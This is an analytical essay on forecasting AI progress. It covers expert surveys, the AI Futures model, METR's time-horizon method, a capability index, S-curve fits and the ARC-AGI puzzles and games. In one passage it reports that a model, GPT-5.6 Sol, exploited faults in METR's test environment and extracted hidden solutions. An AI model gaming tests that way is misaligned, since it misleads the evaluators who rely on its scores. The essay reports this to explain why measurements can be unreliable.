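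Because the definition covers every occupation, the date depends on the last one AI masters. If AI could do almost all office work by 2032 but failed at one profession that consists largely of unusual cases, FRI's definition would not be met until AI mastered that profession too. This may explain much of the difference between the panel and Metaculus, even if the two groups agree about how fast AI is improving on ordinary tasks.

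FRI had earlier asked its panel to compare the end of 2030 with descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even the slow scenario makes an assumption about adaptation, because its factory robots do precise, repetitive tasks that need little adaptability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that the rest of the scenario describes something close to AGI. A respondent who expected much less progress had no suitable description to choose.

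The answers were also easy to misread, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows. FRI asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that each scenario was the best match, but it first reported the averages as probabilities. The average for rapid progress was 23%. Two experts with very different views of the future could both give that answer. One might be certain that 23 in every 100 panellists will choose that scenario, while the other sees a 23% chance that all of them will. FRI has since corrected the wording.

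Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which superforecasters gave a median probability of 8% that six years' worth of AI progress would soon take only two. The median rose to 18% on the condition that AI systems do better than human researchers on month-long projects. A survey could use the same kind of conditional question for unfamiliar tasks. It would ask experts when they expect AGI if performance on such tasks improves as fast as benchmark performance, and again if it improves half as fast. The difference between the two dates would show how much each expert's forecast depends on this assumption.

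### From benchmark tasks to real work in the AI Futures model

Some forecasters calculate a date from a model instead of asking people for one. FutureSearch compared several forecasts by researchers who had published more than one. The forecasts all used roughly the same definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. "Most" is much weaker than FRI's "every occupation", because AI can meet it while still failing at the rarest and strangest work.

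In April 2025, the non-profit AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. For one of the forecasts behind it, forecasters first estimated when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks. They then added time for each difference they identified between the benchmark and real work, such as larger bodies of code and the lack of ready feedback.

The project's later model relies more directly on METR's trend. Its forecasters choose the time horizon a system would need on METR's tasks before it could take over all the programming at an AI company, then calculate when the trend will reach it. They set this horizon much longer than most programming jobs, partly because real tasks are less tidy than test tasks. The project's median dates for automating all the programming have been around 2030.

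If the horizon now is *h*, the required horizon is *H* and the doubling time is *D*, a steady trend reaches *H* after *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*). Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and gives the number of months until a system reaches the required horizon.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
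|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 28 | 42 | 21 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 41 | 62 | 26 |

The figures here are illustrations, not the project's own results. If the time horizon doubles steadily every four months, raising the required horizon from one year to ten delays the forecast date by 13 months. A constant tenfold gap between performance on tests and on real work would add the same delay. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about that gap by a factor of ten and still get the date right to within about a year.

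The column for six months shows a gap that grows because real work improves more slowly than the benchmark. The delay is 6 months for a required horizon of one working month and 21 months for ten working years. A longer required horizon could produce the same date as a slower trend, so a forecaster can conceal a growing gap by using a parameter meant for a constant one. The forecast would look right at first, but its error would grow each year.

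If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings would take 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. Any required horizon, even a thousand years, would then be less than 40 months away. The AI Futures model allows for shrinking doubling times on the argument that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. This is plausible for familiar kinds of projects, but it is much less clear that it applies to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar work. In this version of the calculation, that difference hardly affects the date.

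Programming is the model's first stage. To get from programming to research, the project adds *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. It assumes this skill also improves as developers use more computing power and better methods. Research taste resembles the original insight on AISI's list, but it has no long series of measurements comparable to METR's time horizons, so estimates of how fast it improves depend largely on judgement.

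The AI Futures Project expects systems that can do AI research to speed up work on whatever abilities are still missing. This resembles Erdil's view that later systems will acquire skills their predecessors lacked. Its model can therefore give an early date for general AI without assuming that present systems adapt well, as long as they become good at one field, AI research.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

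Forecasters do not have a good record on unfamiliar tasks, so their assumptions deserve less trust. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted AI test scores for mid-2022. They expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils, and 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The actual scores were about 50% and 68%.

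AI fell short of the forecast on only one of the four tests in Steinhardt's contest. That test measured how well systems recognise pictures that someone has subtly altered to mislead them. It was the closest of the four to a test of unfamiliar situations, because it measured whether a system keeps working when its input changes. One result with the image classifiers of 2022 is weak evidence about today's systems, but it shows that forecasters can, in the same year, be too cautious about test scores in general and too optimistic about robustness.

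Forecasters again underestimated AI progress in mathematics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it an 8.6% chance (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

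The FrontierMath forecast that Bengio and colleagues quote was also wrong. Experts expected AI systems to score 75% by 2030 on problems much easier than those in the hardest part of FrontierMath. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked its panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming competition problems. Hobbs and colleagues report that one of OpenAI's 2025 models solved 83% of the easy problems of this kind, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, FRI concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

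*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. When the project graded its 2025 predictions, the quantities it could measure had progressed about two thirds as fast as predicted. The people who expected the fastest progress were too optimistic even about benchmarks, but they were closer than the forecasters who had given the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance.

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. These results support that claim for skills that have a clear test. However, organisers can only settle a forecast if they can check the outcome, so they favour questions about benchmarks, which test tasks that developers can easily train on. Most of forecasters' track record therefore covers tasks where AI was likely to improve fastest.

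The Olympiad is a partial exception, since its problems are new each year and no system can have memorised them. But systems can practise on decades of earlier problems, so this year's are new instances of a known type, like tomorrow's sudoku. Solving them is good evidence that AI can apply known methods to new problems, but much weaker evidence that it can discover the rules of an unfamiliar activity.

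The underestimates are also not fully independent. MATH, the Olympiad and FrontierMath all test mathematics, and the forecasters underestimated progress on both the Olympiad and FrontierMath partly because they did not foresee how much reasoning models would improve. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to check whether events that forecasters call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.

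Chollet's forecast about the ARC games is the closest thing to a resolved forecast about unfamiliar tasks. Progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, which is evidence against confident claims that AI will stay poor at discovering rules. But the result comes from one forecaster and one kind of game, and it does not show whether AI improved as quickly on other unfamiliar tasks.

Forecasters could build a better record by predicting the first scores on tests that nobody has designed yet. An independent group would write new tasks each year and keep even their general type secret until the leading systems had attempted them. Developers could not train for a particular test, though they might well train their systems on a wider variety of tasks. After several rounds, the organisers could compare the forecast errors on these tests with those on established benchmarks. If forecasters kept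 underestimating scores on the benchmarks while overestimating scores on the new tests by more each year, that would suggest a growing gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

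## How trend lines are fitted and what they leave out

The OECD's scenarios and the AI Futures model both start from METR's time horizon, so their forecasts also omit anything missing from METR's tasks, unless forecasters add it back by judgement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of METR's original paper, explains how METR uses test runs to forecast a date.

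### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR first measures how long people take to complete a set of tasks. The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a professional three seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts. METR used the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts as each task's length, so that one very slow person would not distort it. Researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

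Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success to near-certain failure. For a system with a 50% horizon *h* and a task of length *t*,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(*h*/*t*)))

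The slope β measures how quickly the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon *h* of four hours and a slope β of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so β × log₂(*h*/*t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task length *t* is four hours halved 2.31 times, which is 240 ÷ 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes.

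| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The fivefold difference in this example is typical of the systems Kwa and colleagues tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.4. The 80% horizon also depends on the choice of curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that success has a half-life. In the example, every additional four hours of work would then halve the chance of success, and the 80% horizon would be 77 minutes.

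A firm that wants its invoices right 99 times in 100 needs the horizon for a 99% success rate. The logistic curve in the example puts that horizon at a little over one minute, but METR doesn't publish horizons at such high success rates. Measuring them would take a very large set of tasks with almost no errors in the scoring.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's 50% horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The 80% horizon was shorter but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

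Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend line than in any single horizon. If their sample contains unusually easy tasks, every system's horizon would be overestimated, but the growth from one system to the next would be roughly unaffected. The slope also matters more to a forecast, as they show with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, AI would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long. If systems have shorter horizons on unfamiliar tasks, the effect on the forecast resembles the smaller error when that gap is constant and the larger one when it grows.

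### Whose hours count

The length of a task depends on who does it. METR gave outside contractors some repairs to its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One job was to add simple comments to ten files. It took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and AI models failed at it every time in about 30 attempts. The models' results were much more consistent with the contractors' times than with the maintainers'. If the same gap between contractors and maintainers applied generally, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to roughly 30 to 90 minutes of work for someone who knows the code. However, the experiment was small and used AI systems from 2024.

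METR also calculates its task times only from successful human attempts, and on long tasks, often more than half of the attempts failed. The official times leave out people who gave up or guessed badly, so the longest tasks may be harder than those times suggest. That would make AI progress look slower than it was.

Errors in timing the tasks can also change the slope. METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software, and found that horizons doubled about every 70 days. On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for models from 2024 was 143 days. The benchmark's annotators had estimated that the easiest repairs would take under 15 minutes, which METR converted to an average of about four minutes, but four of these repairs took METR's contractors an average of 33 minutes. Underestimating the time for easy tasks makes older, weaker models look worse than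 they were, which steepens the line. A difference between two slopes may therefore come from misjudged times for short tasks rather than a growing gap in performance.

METR's comparison of domains finds similar trends at very different levels, so a small error in a doubling time can greatly change when one domain would catch up with another. In the OECD's figures, computer chores start with a time horizon 1/76 as long as programming's and would take almost five years to catch up. If their horizon doubled every five months instead of every four, they would take about nine years.

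### Messy tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program scores them, the surroundings seldom change unless the system changes them, and no other people or AI agents take part. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work harder, such as mistakes that cannot be undone or no way to check an answer before submitting it. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each of the longer tasks had. The average task had 3.2 of the 16, and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would involve between 9 and 15.

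One of the 16 features is a "novel situation", which METR defines as an unusual constraint or property that accounts for much of a task's difficulty and without which the task would be significantly easier or more routine. The definition doesn't refer to training data, so a task can count as novel even if a model was trained on many similar ones, and a routine job in an obscure accounting program may not count even if the model was trained on nothing like it. METR reported results for a single score that sums all 16 features, so they don't show how much novelty matters by itself.

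Systems did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. In a straight-line fit, each additional messiness feature lowers success by about 8 percentage points (a coefficient of −0.081), for instance from 50% to 42%. This assumes the plotted quantity is observed success minus expected success, which fits the plot and its caption. An appendix instead defines it as a ratio, which would mean a relative fall, from 50% to 46%. The fit has an R² of 0.251, so messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation that length leaves unexplained.

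AI systems succeeded less often on the messier tasks, but did not clearly improve more slowly on them. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier and messier halves. Equal gains in percentage points do not guarantee equal growth in time horizons, but there is no sign in the data that progress on the messier half had stalled. This is the best direct evidence within METR's own tasks that the gap between tidier and messier tasks is constant.

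Near the middle of the example curve, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by about 15 percentage points, so one extra messy feature has the same effect as making the task about 1.45 times as long. A research paper has roughly 6 to 12 more of these features than the average METR task, which would shorten the horizon by a factor of between 9 and 80. With a doubling every four months, that would delay the trend by one to two years. This calculation assumes that the relation continues past 8 features, where METR has no tasks. The relation must change at some point, because a straight line would give a task with 15 features a success rate below zero.

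METR chose features that seemed to trouble the models of the time, and it also warns that adjustments based on them may work less well for much later models. Changes that people expect to make a task harder for AI can even make it easier. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the folders and files meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned an "AR report", a phrase that was not in the file's actual name, and o1 searched more widely without it.

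Two of the hardest tasks for their length, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", came closer to what Chollet's games test. The solver had to guess a hidden function, and each attempt to gather information carried a penalty. All the models METR tested often had trouble telling whether their answers were right when they had no easy way to check. These observations concern systems up to early 2025, and two task families are far too few to establish a trend.

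### The top of the scale

By 2026, METR's tests were almost too easy to measure the best AI systems. METR (2026) added tasks to its collection in January and made new estimates for 14 of its 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. The larger collection has 228 tasks, but only five take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

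There are so few hard tasks that a handful of successes can change the estimate a lot. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol was even less certain. The model exploited faults in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Depending on how METR treats those runs, the horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270, and METR considers none of the values reliable. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Extracting hidden solutions takes some kind of skill, but a score obtained that way doesn't measure whether the model can do the task.

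Forecasters can respond by leaving out the newest systems. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule and drops every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours before extending the trend line to a horizon of one working year. It also fits the trend to older models only and compares the prediction with models released later. This is a fair test of the dates the line predicts, but only for the kinds of tasks METR already has.

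### One score from many benchmarks

The capability index described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids one of these problems because it combines existing benchmarks, so it doesn't need a special set of tasks or data on how long tasks take humans. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, a statistician can use their results on B to estimate how hard A is compared with C, even though neither model took both A and C.

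The calculation uses the same S-shaped function as METR's, written σ here:

expected score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) would score 23% and GPT-5 (capability 2.65) would score 88%. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. The fit does not use release dates, but the leading models' capability scores still rise in a fairly straight line when plotted against time.

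Rating each model with a single number assumes that whatever makes a model better at one benchmark makes it better at all of them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and say they made it for simplicity. They use the prediction errors to find where it fails. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern, which suggests that the two companies had concentrated on different skills.

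The index cannot predict performance on a skill that no benchmark covers, because it needs a difficulty and a slope for that skill, and results on other tests do not provide them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from before the index existed. In 2013, a plot of speech-recognition scores might have predicted speech recognition in 2015, but it gave no indication that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

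The formula can also hide a growing gap between the index and skill at unfamiliar tasks. Suppose that skill rises half as fast as the index. Scores on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks would then climb half as steeply with *C*, and the fitted α would be low. But Ho and colleagues interpret a low α as a sign that a benchmark mixes very easy tasks with very hard ones. Both explanations fit the same scores, so a tester would have to track success over the years on tasks of similar difficulty within the benchmark to tell them apart.

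The index was checked against METR's horizons. A line from index score to the logarithm of the horizon was fitted to a random 60% of the models METR had measured, then tested on the other 40%. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The check shows that two measures of AI progress agree, which is reassuring because they use mostly different data. It is much weaker as a test of projections, because a random split puts old and new models in both groups, so the line isn't tested on models newer than all those used to fit it.

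The interval on their forecast for October 2028, 2.6 to 30 weeks, appears to include only the uncertainty about the slope of the index. It seems to leave out even the scatter in the conversion from index scores to hours. Each additional unit on the index corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long, and the slope of the trend has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. Starting from GPT-5's score and applying those two rates for three years gives about 440 and 5,000 hours, which are 2.6 and 30 weeks of 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, the range would be 11 to 126.

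### What a unit of progress means

An index score has no natural zero or unit. The predicted test scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all capabilities and difficulties are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of language understanding, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. Because that zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call one model 10% more capable than another.

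Comparisons of speed are more reliable. If the index rises twice as fast in one period as in another, changing the scale's zero or unit doesn't change that ratio. But the comparison still assumes that a step near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a step near the bottom, and that assumption comes from the S-shaped function. A differently shaped curve could stretch the upper part of the scale and turn steady progress into acceleration.

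Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty, so hours are a less consistent unit than their familiarity suggests. They re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, letting the relation between human time and difficulty curve to fit the data. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A system that went from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon had therefore improved much less than one that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Their model also predicted held-out results better than METR's, which assumes a straight line.

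The flat region can mislead a forecaster who is looking for a change in the rate of progress. Systems could pass through it quickly without improving any faster than before, and their horizons would seem to accelerate for a while. Above 30 minutes the relation is close to METR's assumption, so the finding is less of a problem for the recent part of the trend. For unfamiliar tasks, nobody knows where the flat and steep regions lie.

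### A straight line or an S-curve

All these projections depend on the trend line continuing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a slowdown equally well. They took the 15 leading models up to November 2025 and fitted an S-curve to the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits a straight line to their logarithms. The S-curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025, before they wrote the paper. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

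Much of that difference comes from how each side measures error. When error is measured in minutes, getting GPT-2's two seconds wrong by a factor of ten adds almost nothing to the total, while a 20% error on the latest model adds a lot. On a logarithmic scale, the early models count as much as the late ones. A curve fitted in minutes will naturally have the smaller error when the two are compared in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and they present their work as a warning about fragile forecasts rather than as a forecast.

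They also offer a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and the training in step-by-step reasoning, and each follows an S-curve. They prove, for a simplified case, that such a product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as one technology after another matures, and finally levels off. In their fit, the underlying language models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026, after which exponential progress would need another breakthrough.

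Kwa and colleagues had already explained why they did not fit an S-curve. Its early part looks almost exactly like an exponential, so without signs of levelling off, the data can hardly show when a plateau will come. They also had only a dozen or so models, too few to fit a curve with more parameters. These reasons count against the general proposal, though Kwa and colleagues were not replying to the 2026 paper.

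Later measurements are strong evidence against the simpler S-curve. A curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which was fitted to around June 2025. METR's horizons were then about two hours (110 minutes for a model released in April and 137 for one released in August), so the ceiling would be roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that in February 2026, even at the low end of its wide interval, and Claude Mythos Preview was at 16 hours or more by the spring. The version with two technologies has fared better because it put the second inflection in June 2026, just when METR's measurements became too uncertain to test it. Even if a fitted date is wrong, the idea behind this version could still be right. If progress depends on a succession of new methods, a forecaster who extends the line is assuming that another will arrive in time.

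### The trend in late 2026

Anthropic let METR examine internal data from August to October 2026. METR published its review on 5 November, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but called the estimate very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

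The calculation uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included several models that Anthropic had not released. Those models make it hard to explain the rise as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change of speed before or after it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who looks only at public models could still see it that way.

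METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, again with much uncertainty. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with its competitors. The cause affects the forecast because progress may accelerate further if AI is speeding up research, whereas a company can catch up only once and cannot accelerate its spending forever.

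Outsiders can't settle this from the published evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this removal makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers speed up too.

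METR itself warned that the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. It also thought growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison. But further automation of research could make the estimate too low.

For unfamiliar work, the important restriction is the one to well-defined tasks. If progress on unfamiliar tasks had kept pace with the index until October 2025 and then continued at the old rate, by October 2026 the measured tasks would have gained two years of progress at that rate and the unfamiliar ones only one. The gap between them, previously constant, would have grown even though progress on unfamiliar tasks had not slowed. If AI-assisted research improves general methods, progress on both might have accelerated together. METR's figure is compatible with either case, because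 the index has no separate series for tasks that developers had not trained on.

Naam thinks the gap is already growing, because horizons converted from the index were 33 times too long for research tasks inside OpenAI. But he credits METR with recognising that benchmarks differ from real jobs and with working on better tests, including in another report published in November 2026.

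## The ARC-AGI tests of unseen puzzles and games

The ARC-AGI tests come closer than a capability index to measuring progress on tasks that developers have not trained for. Chollet published the first, a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation added harder puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and the games of ARC-AGI-3 a year later. AI systems did badly on all three for a while and then improved very quickly.

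### A puzzle and a game

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle usually shows two to six pairs of grids made of coloured cells. One hidden rule turns the left-hand grid of every pair into the right-hand grid. The solver then gets a new left-hand grid and has to fill in the right-hand one.

Suppose the first left-hand grid contains a red shape of nine cells, a blue shape of four and some stray green cells, and only the red shape remains on the right. The solver might guess that the rule is to keep whatever is red. In the next pair, a red shape disappears and a larger blue one stays, so the rule might instead be to keep the largest shape. If the third pair fits that rule, the solver applies it to the new grid. This puzzle is invented, but its rule is one of the examples in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), in which the IT company Cognizant describes its own puzzle-solving model. People need about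 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2, where several rules may apply in sequence or a shape may have a meaning that the solver must work out.

The solver of a puzzle can see all the evidence from the start, whereas the player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to find it. In the game with the code name cd82, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and knows which keys are available, but not what they do or how to win. One key turns a container. Another dips it, and paint appears. There is a small picture in the top left corner. From these observations, a player can work out that the goal is to copy the picture and that the container must face the right way before each dip. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that eight of the 11 people who tried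 cd82 finished all six levels, while two never got past the second.

### Keeping the tasks unfamiliar

The foundation has made 135 games and published only 25. It uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models, which run on their developers' computers, so there is a small risk of a leak. It guards the other 55 for its competition. The puzzles were less well protected, because developers had plenty of practice material that resembled the test. *Navigating ARC-AGI*, an unofficial guide, lists about 1,000 public training puzzles and 120 in each hidden set. The foundation made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them rules that overlap little with the public games' rules.

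The designers also allow only what psychologists call core knowledge. Players may need to know that objects persist and collide, that a shape can be symmetrical or enclose another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". The designers keep even the games' informal names secret, because a name could reveal the aim. Gaps in general knowledge therefore can't explain a system's failures, and a system can't succeed by recalling answers it has read.

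To check that two games were different enough, the designers tried to write one program that solved both. If that program was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, two games with separate 300-line solutions would probably be too similar if a single 300-line program solved both. This check compares ARC games only with one another. The designers used their own judgement to decide whether the games differed from existing video games, and only a developer knows what practice games it has generated for its own models.

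The last safeguard was to test the games on people. The ARC Prize Foundation paid almost 500 members of the public to play in San Francisco, and about ten people tried each game once. A game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The foundation therefore calls the games 100% solvable by humans, but a typical person does not solve all of them. On the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

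### Scoring by moves

A system's score for a level depends on how many moves it needs compared with people:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves and an AI system takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 0.01, or 1%.

| AI moves, for a human baseline of 10 | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The case in the last row can't occur in official runs, because ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of moves. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so thinking doesn't add to the total.

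Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with six levels, the first counts for 1/21 and the last for 6/21. With 55 hidden games, finishing one such first level as efficiently as a person adds less than 0.09 percentage points to the total score. A total of 0.5%, about the best in the spring of 2026, is therefore equivalent to finishing roughly six first levels that efficiently. The designers intended first levels as tutorials.

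ARC Prize changed the scoring in April 2026. The original baseline for each level was the second-best human player, but a single lucky choice could give that player an unbeatable count. The new baseline is the median among the people who finished the level. People who got stuck still don't affect it, just as failed attempts don't affect METR's task times. The foundation also raised the maximum for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one clumsy level would cost an otherwise efficient player less. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. In either case, a whole game can't score more than 100%.)

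ARC Prize put the effect of these scoring changes at about half a percentage point, which would barely alter a good player's score but was significant for the models of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% in The Decoder's report on the launch and 0.50% in the revised paper, moving it ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A forecaster who compared the two scores could have mistaken the change in scoring for a doubling in ability.

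Squaring can also make steady improvement look like a late surge. If a system needs 5 times as many moves as a person, then 2.5 times, then 1.25 times, it has halved its number of moves twice, but its score rises from 4% to 16% to 64%. Squaring probably isn't the main reason for the surge in 2026, because ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Most of the rise seems to have come from games that models had previously not understood at all.

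### Three records of progress

Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024, but their scores on ARC-AGI-1 improved little. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of handwritten operations, and most solvers worked this way for another three years. Progress then came from methods that let a model adapt while it works on a puzzle. In the 2024 competition, one entry scored 53.5% using *test-time training*, in which a model trains briefly on a puzzle's examples before answering. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 followed. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that don't work through intermediate steps still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026.

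A forecaster in 2023 who extended the ARC-AGI-1 trend would have predicted slow progress. That prediction would have held for larger versions of the same models but not for AI as a whole. This history suggests that some unfamiliar tasks require a method that more of the same training doesn't provide. The earlier scores didn't show when such a method would arrive.

On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 3% in May 2025 to over 90% in July 2026. Reasoning models already existed in May 2025, so the rise did not require another change like their introduction. The 3% score was therefore not a limit on what reasoning models could do.

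Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. The table gives scores on the hidden games under the foundation's standard conditions.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The last score comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The model was new when Zvi mentioned it in *AI #195* on 19 November.

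In May, a forecaster had almost no useful data. A straight line through the scores for March and 1 May slopes slightly downwards and gives about 0.2% for 3 September. Plotting only the record would have given a flat line at 0.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored more than a hundred times that. Erdil had warned about this problem with near-zero scores.

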